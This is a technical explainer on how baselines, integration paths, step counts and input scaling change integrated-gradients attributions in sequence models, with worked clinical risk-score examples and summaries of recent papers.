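# How modelling choices change integrated-gradients attributions in sequence models

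## What integrated gradients computes on a sequence

Integrated gradients explains a single output of a neural network by comparing it with the output on a reference input, called the baseline, and dividing the difference among the entries of the actual input. Each entry's signed share is its attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave the method its standard form and tried it on image, text and chemistry models. Others have since applied it to models that take sequences as input, such as hospital measurements over time or the channels of a sensor.

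In sequence models, integrated-gradients attributions depend on decisions that many modellers treat as routine: how to scale the inputs, what number to use for a missing measurement, and whether to train the network on one task or several. Because of how the method calculates attributions, any of these decisions may change them a lot while hardly changing predictive accuracy.

### The formula and the sum

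A sequence input is a table with one row per time step and one column per feature. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) write it in *TIMING* as $x \in \mathbb{R}^{T \times D}$, with $T$ time steps and $D$ features. Integrated gradients gives every entry $x_{t,d}$ its own attribution. *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements* (2026) applies it to recordings with 37 channels and 150 time steps, so one explanation consists of 5,550 attributions. Each attribution is for one feature at one time step, such as heart rate at a given hour, so a single figure for heart rate needs a rule for adding up its attributions over time.

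The model must also produce one number to explain, the target output. For a classifier, this could be the probability of a class or its logit, the score before conversion to a probability. *GNN-VIEW* (Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues, 2026) explains weather forecasts for one variable at one grid point and one time.

Write $F$ for the target output and $x'$ for the baseline, which is a table of the same shape as $x$. The attribution of the entry at time $t$ and feature $d$ is

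$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x) = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}} \, d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves along a straight path from the baseline to the actual input. At $\alpha = 0.5$, every entry at every time step is halfway between its baseline value and its actual value. The partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one entry changes and the others stay fixed. The integral averages that rate over the path, and the factor in front multiplies the average by the difference between the entry's actual and baseline values.

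The gradient at the actual input can miss a feature's effect because networks saturate. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. The slope is 1 on the first half of that path and 0 on the second, so integrated gradients multiplies the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 to get 1. Saturation is common in real networks. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually brightened photographs from black and found that an image classifier's output had flattened by $\alpha = 0.2$ for most of them.

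A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x) \approx (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}} .$$

One backward pass computes the derivatives for all entries, so the method needs about $m$ gradient evaluations however many entries the table has.

The exact attributions add up to the output difference:

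$$\sum_{t,d} \mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x) = F(x) - F(x') .$$

This property, called completeness, follows from the chain rule. The rate at which the output changes with $\alpha$ is the sum, over all entries, of the partial derivative times $x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}$. Integrating each term from $\alpha = 0$ to $1$ gives that entry's attribution, so the attributions sum to the total change in output.

### A risk score with two features

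This constructed example uses a risk score with a single time step, $F = 0.02 \times \text{heart rate} + 0.5 \times \text{lactate}$, for a patient with a heart rate of 110 and a lactate of 4. The baseline is the population mean.

| Feature | Weight | Patient | Mean | Standard deviation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.02 | 110 | 80 | 20 | 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 |
| Lactate | 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 |

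The patient scores 4.2 and the baseline scores 2.35. The two attributions sum to the difference, 1.85, and lactate accounts for about two thirds of it. These numbers don't depend on the standard deviations, which matter only when the inputs are rescaled.

In a linear score, the partial derivatives are the weights, which are the same at every point. A single step therefore gives the exact answer, and any path between the two endpoints gives the same attributions. Only a different baseline, patient or set of weights could change the 0.6 and the 1.25. In a network, the number of steps and the path can also change the attributions.

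### Properties that hold for any network

Besides completeness, integrated gradients has some properties that do a lot of work when people argue about what an attribution means.

Integrated gradients is linear in the model, so if the output is $a f_1 + b f_2$, the attributions are $a$ times those for $f_1$ plus $b$ times those for $f_2$. Averaging the outputs of two networks therefore averages their attributions.

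Integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to an unused feature. A feature is unused only if the model's output stays the same whatever value the feature takes, including values that no patient has.

Implementation invariance means that two models computing the same function get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. Integrated gradients has this property because it uses gradients with respect to the inputs, which depend only on the function. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers networks in which multiplying one weight matrix by a constant and dividing its neighbour by the same constant leaves the function unchanged. This rescaling changes the gradients with respect to the weights but not those with respect to the inputs. However, Sundararajan and colleagues define "the same function" as equal outputs for *all* inputs, and data can only show that outputs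 are equal for some of them.

Replacing the straight path with a curved one preserves all of these properties and changes only how the total is split between entries. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with $\min(x_1, x_2)$, a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line, $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so it gets the entire change of 1 and $x_2$ gets nothing. If the path instead raises one feature to its final value before changing the other, the feature that changes last gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 1/2. They call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". They also claimed that the straight path is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike, but *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) constructs a counterexample, while still recommending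 straight lines as the simplest choice. The straight path is therefore a sensible convention, and the attributions depend on it.

### How many steps, and how to check

Sundararajan and colleagues originally advised 20 to 300 steps, which they found enough to approximate the integral within 5%. They needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation system built on an LSTM, a recurrent network, because it was highly nonlinear. According to the tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, the number can run into the thousands. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) used 50 steps for images and 64 for tabular data, with integration rules that are more accurate on smooth functions than the plain sum above.

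No fixed number of steps is safe for every model, so the practical test is the completeness gap, which is the sum of the computed attributions minus the output difference that sum should equal. If the gap is too large, a larger $m$ is needed. In a constructed example, $F = x_1 x_2$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, the exact attributions are 1/2 each. The plain sum gives a total of $1 + 1/m$, which is 5% too much at 20 steps and 1% too much at 100. Evaluating the gradients at the midpoints of the steps removes the error for this function.

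In *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions*, Mayank, Yogesh and colleagues (2026) report the gap for a small transformer trained to detect the regions where fast solar wind runs into slow. Its inputs have 864 time steps and 11 features. With 128 integration steps, the mean gap (which they call convergence delta, its other common name) stayed below 0.01 across the test set. That is probably negligible, because the output difference is probably large. The target output is a sum of logits over the time steps that belong to the event, and an average event lasts about 37 hours, or some 220 ten-minute steps. But the paper does not give the output difference, and a low mean can hide a few sequences with large gaps.

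Dividing the gap by the output difference works unless the difference is close to zero, which makes the ratio very large. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which presents a variant of the method, avoids this on synthetic data by dividing the summed absolute gaps by the summed absolute output differences. On two biological datasets, where near-zero differences are more common, it reports only the absolute gap.

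A small gap is necessary for accurate attributions but doesn't guarantee them. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the numerical error in the *summed* integral, so errors in individual attributions can cancel. For example, let $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2$, with the same baseline and input as before. The exact attributions are 1 and −1. With 10 steps, the plain sum gives 1.1 and −1.1. Each is off by 10%, but the gap is zero. Doubling the number of steps reveals the error, because the attributions shrink to 1.05 and −1.05.

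The gap also can't be used to detect a change in the path, because the attributions' total depends only on the path's two endpoints, as *Time series saliency maps* (2025) points out. An analyst who changes the preprocessing can therefore get different attributions even though both sets satisfy completeness exactly.

### Three routes from a modelling choice to the attributions

A modelling choice can change integrated-gradients attributions by changing the baseline, the path or the learned function.

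The baseline can change without anyone deciding to change it. An analyst who always uses an all-zero baseline is comparing the patient with a heart rate of 0 if the inputs are raw, and with the average patient if the means have been subtracted. In the risk score, the raw zero baseline gives heart rate an attribution of 2.2 and lactate 2.0, which reverses the order of the two features. In an early demonstration, *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) added constants to a network's inputs and found that whether the shift affected integrated gradients depended on the reference point and the kind of shift. Attributions depend on the difference between the actual value and the baseline, so changing the placeholder for a missing measurement can also change them, even though it alters the input rather than the baseline.

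A nonlinear transform of a feature bends the path. Mayank and colleagues took the logarithm of proton temperature before feeding it to their model. The path is straight in log temperature, so halfway between 40,000 and 160,000 kelvin it passes through 80,000 instead of 100,000, while features without a logarithm pass through their ordinary midpoints. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) uses the chain rule, as a step in a proof, to show that attributions along a path in the transformed inputs equal attributions along the corresponding path in the original inputs. In a constructed example that again uses $x_1 x_2$, the model receives $\sqrt{x_1}$ and squares it internally. The predictions and endpoints stay the same, but the attributions change from 1/2 each to 2/3 for $x_1$ and 1/3 for $x_2$. Affine rescaling, which only multiplies by a constant and adds another, does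 not bend the path.

Retraining a model with new scaling, a different placeholder, an extra task or just another random seed will generally produce different weights and therefore a different learned function $F$. Some of these choices also affect attributions in other ways. For example, if a team changes its placeholder and retrains, both the distance to the baseline and $F$ change, so the team can't tell which change mattered by comparing attributions before and after.

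### Agreement on the data, disagreement off it

Retraining a model can change its attributions even if its predictions stay nearly identical. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because two models can agree on every realistic input and still differ on the interpolated inputs between the baseline and the input being explained.

Suppose a record contains two flags, for mechanical ventilation and for sedation, and every patient in this hospital has either both flags at 0 or both at 1. One model outputs the product of the flags and another outputs the ventilation flag alone, so they agree on every patient. Halfway along the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, however, the product model outputs 0.25 and the other outputs 0.5. Integrated gradients splits the attribution evenly between the flags for the product model, but gives all of it to ventilation for the other. No patient has the intermediate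 values on this path, so no amount of data from this hospital could distinguish the two models.

Real sequences have the same problem. Jang and colleagues observe that a zero baseline shrinks the whole series towards zero at once, which can put the intermediate points outside the regions covered by the training data and make the gradients there unreliable. Starting from a real record only partly solves this. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) notes that the endpoints are then real, but the points between them remain unsupported. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), on bank forecasting, adds that interpolating between discrete objects, such as two different sets of loans, can create invalid states.

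Even a path made up entirely of realistic inputs is no protection. Suppose a model reads heart rate at two successive hours, and in the training data the two readings are always equal. Three linear models then predict identically on every record. With a baseline of 80 at both hours and a patient at 110 at both hours, their attributions are:

| Weight, earlier hour | Weight, later hour | Attribution, earlier hour | Attribution, later hour |
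|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.6 | 1.2 |

The two readings are equal at every point on the path, as they are in the data. But the partial derivative measures the effect of changing one reading while holding the other fixed, and the data contain no example of that. A penalty on squared weights during training would favour the even split. Without one, the outcome depends largely on the starting weights. A routine training setting therefore determines whether the earlier hour's attribution is positive, negative or zero, and completeness holds in all three rows.

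*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) reports a test of this kind, using data in which the second time step is an exact multiple of the first, $x_2 = \delta x_1$. The first model computes $\beta x_2$, and the second computes $\beta x_2 + \gamma (x_2 - \delta x_1)$, where the added term is zero on all the data. Integrated gradients gave $x_1$ a score of 0.00 under the first model and 0.20 under the second. The paper counts this as a failure because it holds that models which agree on the data should receive the same attributions.

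That verdict depends on what the attributions are for. The 0.20 correctly describes the function, since the second model does respond to the first time step and its output would be affected if a faulty sensor broke the link between the two readings. But it is wrong as a description of what drives predictions on data like these. FIT and WinIT, which replace a reading with a plausible draw given the other readings, correctly score the first time step 0.00 in this test. But they also score it 0.00 in a companion test where the link between the steps is noisy and the model does use the first step, which integrated gradients scores at 0.40.

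## Choosing the baseline

Attributions depend on the baseline to which the input is compared. With the population mean as the baseline, the patient in the risk score example above (heart rate 110, lactate 4) gets 0.6 for heart rate and 1.25 for lactate. Suppose that yesterday the same patient had a heart rate of 75 and a lactate of 3.5. With those values as the baseline, heart rate gets 0.7 and lactate gets 0.25.

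| Baseline | Heart rate | Lactate | Score at baseline | Attribution, heart rate | Attribution, lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Population mean | 80 | 1.5 | 2.35 | 0.6 | 1.25 |
| A healthy record | 70 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Same patient yesterday | 75 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

The order of the features reverses when the baseline changes from the population mean to yesterday's values, and both orders are correct. Lactate is the main reason this patient scores higher than an average patient, but it was already high yesterday, so it explains little of the rise since then.

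The choice of baseline also changes attributions in real models. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones et al., 2026) describes an experiment by Mamalakis and co-workers, who trained a network to predict the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. With a baseline of zero, the attributions for 2022 accounted for the difference between the predicted 15.4°C and 0°C, and the tropics and subtropics dominated. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they accounted for the warming since the pre-industrial period and highlighted land and the midlatitude oceans. With the map for 2025, they accounted for a difference of only 0.3°C and were small. Higgs and colleagues consider all three baselines physically defensible.

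### All zeros

An all-zero baseline is easy to set up and is often the default. PyHealth, a Python library for health-record models, uses near-zero values for continuous features by default. With raw measurements, this baseline compares each patient with someone whose vital signs are all close to zero.

Zero is a sensible reference where it means that something is absent, such as a drug nobody gave or rain that didn't fall. For most measurements it means something else. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses the example of a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, so it is a poor stand-in for "no information". And if a record did contain a blood sugar of 0, that entry would get an attribution of exactly zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference from the baseline. Integrated gradients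 is blind in this way to any value that matches the baseline. (If zero is also the placeholder for missing measurements, the same blindness applies to every missing entry.)

In a physical system, the all-zero state may never occur. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a standard three-equation example of chaos. The system's trajectories settle onto a set of states called the attractor. In the original coordinates, the all-zero state lies off the attractor, so attributions relative to it explain departures from a state the system never visits. After normalisation, zero becomes the mean state.

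### The training mean

When the baseline is the training mean, the attributions explain why the model's output differs from its output for an average input. This is often a natural comparison, and each entry of the baseline is at least a plausible value.

The values in a mean baseline may not be plausible together. Higgs and colleagues point out that the mean of a dynamical system may be a state the system can't reach. In hospital data, if 30% of patients are on a ventilator, the mean ventilator value is 0.3, but each patient is either on a ventilator or not. A mean taken over all time steps also makes every feature constant, while real patients' measurements fluctuate.

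The output at the mean input also differs from the mean output in most nonlinear models. In a constructed example, a risk score is $F = (\text{temperature} - 37)^2$, and half the patients have a temperature of 36 and half 38. Every patient scores 1, but the score at the mean temperature, 37, is 0. With the mean input as the baseline, each patient's attribution is therefore 1, and it would be wrong to describe it as explaining "why this patient is above average", because every patient's score equals the average.

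### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients, a method by Erion and co-workers, fixes that last problem by averaging attributions over many baselines instead of averaging the baselines first. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the formula, here in the notation for sequences:

$$\mathrm{EG}_{t,d}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}} \right] .$$

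Here $D$ is a distribution of baselines, such as the training records, and $U(0,1)$ is the uniform distribution. To estimate the attributions, the computer repeatedly draws a baseline from $D$ and a point on the path from it to $x$, evaluates the gradient there, and averages the results. The attributions sum to $F(x)$ minus the average output over $D$, which is what most people mean by "compared with the average patient".

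In the temperature example, integrated gradients with the mean as the baseline gives a new patient at 37 an attribution of 0. Expected gradients gives −1, because this patient scores 1 less than everyone else. For the linear risk score, the two methods agree exactly.

Every baseline can now be a real record, but the analyst still has to choose $D$. All patients, patients on the same ward and patients who survived each give a different comparison. Averaging can also hide disagreement between baselines. A feature that gets +1 relative to half of them and −1 relative to the other half averages to 0, as if the model didn't use it. The paths also connect unrelated patients, so the points along them can be as unrealistic as before.

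Random noise is a worse choice for $D$, since noise doesn't resemble any record. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* also considers a blurred copy of the input and finds it biased towards fine detail, because blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. A smoothed copy of a time series should have the same bias. If a patient's heart rate stays at 140 all day, smoothing leaves it at 140, so its attribution is zero throughout.

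### A healthy or neutral record

In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) study a network that recognises physical activity from electrocardiograms. They use a recording of the same person at rest as the baseline. They reject the all-zero baseline because no physiological condition produces an electrocardiogram of zeros. Doctors often make a similar comparison, either with a healthy person or with the same patient at rest.

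A recording of a real person is an input that the model could have met, but it may start at a different point in the heartbeat from the target signal. If the two are half a beat out of step, the interpolated signal halfway along the path has twice as many spikes, each at half the height, and looks like a weak heartbeat at double speed. Getnet and colleagues reduce this problem by shifting the baseline in time. They estimate the length of one heartbeat, try every shift within it, and keep the shifted baseline whose product with the target signal, summed over time, is largest in absolute value. This aligns the starting points but can't align every beat if the heart is faster during exercise than at rest.

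Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, generate a healthy version of each patient's record as the baseline. They argue that a baseline should contain little evidence for the disease, be a plausible medical input and stay close to the record being explained, a combination they call semantic missingness. Zeros and noise may also meet the first condition, but they argue that this isn't enough.

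Oesophageal manometry, which records pressure in the gullet, shows why the choice of baseline matters. Some disorders appear as an absence of the normal pressure waves, so the signal in the diseased region is already near zero. It barely differs from a zero baseline, so integrated gradients assigns almost no attribution to the region a doctor would examine.

Geiger and colleagues generated the healthy versions in two ways. One used an autoencoder, a network that compresses the record into a short code, and adjusted that code until the classifier favoured the healthy class. The other added noise to the record and removed it again with a diffusion model conditioned on the healthy class. They then measured what fraction of the total attribution fell outside the region that experts had marked as diseased, so lower is better:

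| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Expected gradients, 50 training samples | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Mean of healthy samples | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Generated healthy version, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Generated healthy version, autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

The generated baselines did best on all three datasets but still left 60% or more of the attribution outside the marked region. On brain scans, the mean of the healthy samples did much worse than a baseline of zeros, probably because averaging many healthy brains produces a blur that doesn't look like a brain.

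Part of the improvement is built in. If the baseline differs from the record only in the diseased region, integrated gradients can't put any attribution elsewhere, whatever the model does. This doesn't explain all of the improvement, because subtracting the healthy version from the record, without using the classifier's gradients, left 87% to 97% outside the region. But the test measures whether the attributions fall where experts would expect, and a classifier may rely on something else. Geiger and colleagues found a hint of this when they discarded all attributions outside the marked region and removed pixels in the order given by the rest. The classifier's confidence did not fall quickly, but they couldn't tell whether it was using information from outside the region or reacting to the unnatural edits.

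They also prove that the attributions from a baseline differ from those from a perfect healthy version by at most a constant times the distance between the baseline and that version. A slightly imperfect baseline can therefore cause only a limited error. The closer of two baselines may still give less accurate attributions, because the theorem only bounds the worst-case error.

This work addresses errors that come from a badly chosen baseline, with the model and the record held fixed. Applying the approach to hospital time series would require a generator that can produce a convincing healthy version of a sick patient's week, and any flaws in the generator would show up as attributions.

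### Padding, unknown and mask tokens

Diagnosis codes and words have no intermediate values. PyHealth's documentation gives the example of type 2 diabetes stored as code number 245, with 0 used to pad short records. Interpolating between them gives numbers like 61.25, which correspond to no code. These models first turn each code into a vector, called an embedding, so integrated gradients interpolates between embeddings instead. The analyst then needs a baseline embedding that represents the absence of a code.

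PyHealth's default baseline for codes is the token for an unknown code. *BiPETE* (2025), a transformer that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from health records, uses a sequence of padding tokens. Neither baseline is quite right. A record full of unknown codes could also describe a patient with many rare diagnoses. Padding is closer to "nothing", but no patient's record consists entirely of padding, and many transformers skip padded positions, so their training may never have given the padding embedding a meaning.

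A model can instead learn to represent missing information. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Steerling-8B, to restore tokens replaced with a mask token. The fraction of masked tokens varied from none to all. The model therefore learned a representation of "no information at this position", and a baseline made of mask tokens is the kind of input it was trained on.

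That last step depends on the masking rate. If a health-record model were trained with only 15% of its codes masked, a fully masked record would be unlike its training data. Even in Steerling-8B, the points between the endpoints are also unlike the training data, because training either masks a token or leaves it alone and never blends the two.

Many transformers build each token by adding an embedding for the feature's identity to an embedding for its value. Setting the whole token to zero removes both. Nelson (2026), in *Beyond Attention*, studied a transformer that classifies gut bacteria samples, where each token combines a species with its abundance. His baseline keeps the species embedding and replaces only the abundance embedding with the one for zero abundance. In preliminary runs, this gave a much smaller completeness gap than an all-zero token at the same number of steps, though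 he did not compare them systematically. The same approach should work for time series models that add embeddings for the feature and the hour, with only the value changing along the path. The baseline as a whole is still artificial, because real samples often have zero abundance of one species but rarely of every species.

### Keeping the path close to real sequences

A realistic baseline doesn't guarantee a realistic path, as the out-of-step heartbeats show. One response is to change less of the sequence at a time. Enguehard (2023), in *Time Interpret*, which introduces a library for explaining time series models, proposes temporal integrated gradients. To explain the reading at time $t$, the method cuts off everything after $t$, keeps everything before $t$ at its actual value, and interpolates only the last step:

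$$\mathrm{TIG}_{t,d}(x) = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1},\ x'_t + \alpha (x_t - x'_t)\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}} \, d\alpha .$$

Most of each interpolated sequence is then real data. Only the last step can be unrealistic, and with a baseline of zero it will be. The model also has to give a sensible output for a shortened sequence. This is natural for a model that updates its forecast every hour, but not for one trained only on complete records.

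The attributions at time $t$ now explain what the newest readings added to the forecast, given the patient's history. Before any normalisation, they sum to the change in that hour's output, so their total over all hours does not generally equal $F(x) - F(x')$.

This matters for conditions that persist. In a constructed example, the score is 0.02 times the highest heart rate so far, the baseline is 80, and the patient has a heart rate of 110 for two hours. At the first hour, moving from 80 to 110 raises the score by 0.6. At the second hour, the history already contains a 110, so the attribution is zero. That zero means the second hour added nothing new to the score, not that it was harmless.

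Another response is to move the baseline towards the middle of the data. In *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories*, Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson (2026) use the mean input embedding over the validation set as the baseline for transformers that read sequences of clinical codes. This keeps the interpolated points near typical sequences in embedding space. They tested it on predicting new heart failure in MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records, and early death in a second dataset, MDC. On both, the mean embedding improved two measures of faithfulness. Removing the highest-ranked codes changed the prediction more, and keeping only those codes changed it less.

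The mean embedding has no clinical meaning, since no code has that embedding. Using it as the baseline makes the gradients along the path more trustworthy, but the resulting comparison is hard to explain to a doctor.

Amirahmadi and colleagues also wanted shorter explanations, because integrated gradients tends to spread attribution over many codes. Their group-sparse variant keeps the straight path but changes the spacing of the steps, using $\alpha = s^\theta$ for evenly spaced $s$. With $\theta = 2$, for example, more steps fall near the baseline. For each patient, the method picks the $\theta$ that minimises the sum of the lengths of the codes' attribution vectors. This reduced the sum by 9–18% and hardly changed the two faithfulness measures.

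Changing the spacing of steps along the same line can't change the exact integral, as long as each step is weighted in proportion to its length. The reduction must come from the numerical approximation or from a different weighting of the steps, so anyone using the method should check the completeness gap at the chosen $\theta$. The two parts of this work address unreliable gradients far from the data and explanations that are too diffuse, and neither is designed to make attributions agree when someone retrains the model.

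### Stability under small changes to the input

Attributions can also be unstable when the baseline and the model stay the same and only the input changes slightly. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, address this problem for image classifiers. Their method follows the path in small steps and, at each step, divides the change in output among the features. The weight for feature $i$ is

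$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2 / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2 / \tau)} ,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for that feature and $\tau$ is a setting that controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. A large $\tau$ makes the weights nearly equal, so noise in the gradients has little effect on them.

Myana and colleagues used a black baseline, 200 steps and, after some tuning, $\tau = 3$. To measure stability, they made 50 small random changes to each of 100 images and recorded the largest resulting change in the attributions. For ResNet101, one of the six networks tested, this was 0.69 with integrated gradients and 0.000086 with their method. This comparison overstates the improvement because it ignores how large the attributions are to begin with. On a measure that accounts for their size, the figures were 30.3 and 1.07. Across all six networks, the improvement on this second measure ranged from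 about 4-fold to 84-fold. On tests of whether the highest-ranked pixels matter to the model, the method was only about as good as the strongest existing one.

The weights that provide this stability also give credit to inputs the model ignores, which matters more for a table of clinical features than for a photograph. Suppose the risk score has a third input that the model ignores. Its gradient is 0, but $\exp(0) = 1$, so its weight isn't zero. With $\tau = 3$, the total of 1.85 relative to the population mean splits into 0.60 for heart rate, 0.65 for lactate and 0.60 for the ignored input. Integrated gradients gives 0.6, 1.25 and 0. A smaller $\tau$ would shrink the ignored input's share but never remove it. The weights are also never negative, so at any step where the output rises, a feature that lowers it still gets positive credit.

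The method also still requires choosing a baseline. Myana and colleagues tried twelve alternatives to a black baseline on two networks. Other constant baselines gave results close to those for black, but non-constant baselines agreed less well.

### One convention or a baseline for each question

Using the same baseline everywhere makes attributions comparable. Suppose two patients both have a lactate of 4 today, but yesterday the first had 3.5 and the second had 1. Lactate gets an attribution of 1.25 for both patients if the baseline is the population mean, but 0.25 for the first and 1.5 for the second if the baseline is each patient's own value from yesterday. Someone who ranks features across a whole hospital, or compares two versions of a model, will usually want identical readings in a linear score to get identical attributions. A fixed convention also stops analysts from trying several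 baselines and reporting the one that gives the answer they like.

On the other hand, a fixed baseline may make the wrong comparison for the user's question. A doctor who wants to know why an alarm went off this morning needs a comparison with the patient's values from yesterday. Using the population mean as the baseline would highlight lactate, even though it has barely changed since yesterday.

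The two aims conflict less than they seem to, because a convention can be a rule instead of a fixed set of numbers. "Each patient's values 24 hours earlier" applies to every patient and still fits the doctor's question. It is important to choose the question first and then the rule, before looking at any attributions. For comparing patients on continuous measurements, I think expected gradients over a stated group of real records are probably the best starting point, because the total of the attributions is then easy to interpret.

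 Its cost is the extra sampling, and its paths still need checking.

It is fine to run several baselines and report each result with the question it answers, but not to average the results as a compromise. The average of the results for the population mean and for yesterday is 0.65 for heart rate and 0.75 for lactate. In this linear score, those are exactly the attributions relative to a heart rate of 77.5 and a lactate of 2.5. These values are halfway between the population mean and yesterday's values, so the averaged result answers neither of the original questions.

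## Scaling the inputs

The numbers that represent a baseline such as "the average patient" depend on how the analyst has scaled the inputs. Changing the units does not change a given model's attributions if the analyst converts the baseline along with the data. If the analyst instead keeps the baseline at all zeros, the comparison changes with the scaling.

### Affine scale invariance

Z-scoring, min-max scaling and a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit are all affine. Each feature $d$ gets new values $u_{t,d} = c_d x_{t,d} + b_d$, with $c_d \neq 0$. Let $G$ be the same model in the new units, so that $G(u) = F(x)$ for every input, and convert the baseline $x'$ to $u'$ by the same rule. The constant $b_d$ cancels in the difference between input and baseline, which becomes $c_d$ times as large. The derivative per new unit is $1/c_d$ times the derivative per old unit. The two factors cancel:

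$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(u, u', G) = c_d (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{1}{c_d} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}} \, d\alpha = \mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x, x', F) .$$

This also requires the two paths to pass through the same physical states, which they do. For example, halfway between 32°F and 212°F is 122°F, which is 50°C, halfway between 0°C and 100°C.

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, prove this property, affine scale invariance, for every path whose shape is a fixed pattern stretched to fit the two endpoints. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue for it with the example of temperature, since a feature's zero point and units should not determine its attribution. (In the formula they print, the two functions have changed places, so the earlier paper's version is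 the one to implement.)

Affine scale invariance also fills a gap in the argument for the straight path. Treating interchangeable features alike doesn't single out that path, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that adding affine scale invariance does, among paths on which no feature reverses direction. Roughly, rescaling can turn any baseline into all zeros and any input into all ones. All the features then start at the same value and end at the same value, so treating them alike means moving them together.

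The safest approach is to store the baseline in clinical units and scale it with the same code as the data. In the risk score, min-max scaling with a heart rate range of 40 to 180 and a lactate range of 0.5 to 10 converts the population means to 0.286 and 0.105. With these values as the baseline, the attributions are 0.6 and 1.25, the same as in the original units. Because the invariance holds for each entry, it also holds for any sum over entries.

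### Keeping zero as the baseline

Now suppose the analyst uses zeros each time. The score for the patient is 4.2 under all three scalings, but zero stands for a different patient in each:

| Scaling | Heart rate and lactate at zero | Attribution, heart rate | Attribution, lactate | Heart rate's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 52% |
| Z-score | 80 and 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 32% |
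| Min-max | 40 and 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.75 | 44% |

The completeness gap doesn't reveal the problem, because the baseline score also changes, from 0 to 2.35 to 1.05. Another common check, recommended by Sundararajan and colleagues, is that the baseline score is near zero. This doesn't reveal the problem either, because the only row that passes compares the patient with someone who has no pulse.

With min-max scaling, the attributions depend on the lowest value in the training data but not the highest. If a loose sensor once recorded a heart rate of 20, the range becomes 20 to 180 and the attribution for heart rate rises to 1.8, above that of lactate. Max-abs scaling, which divides each feature by its largest absolute value, keeps zero at zero, so the attributions are 2.2 and 2.0 again.

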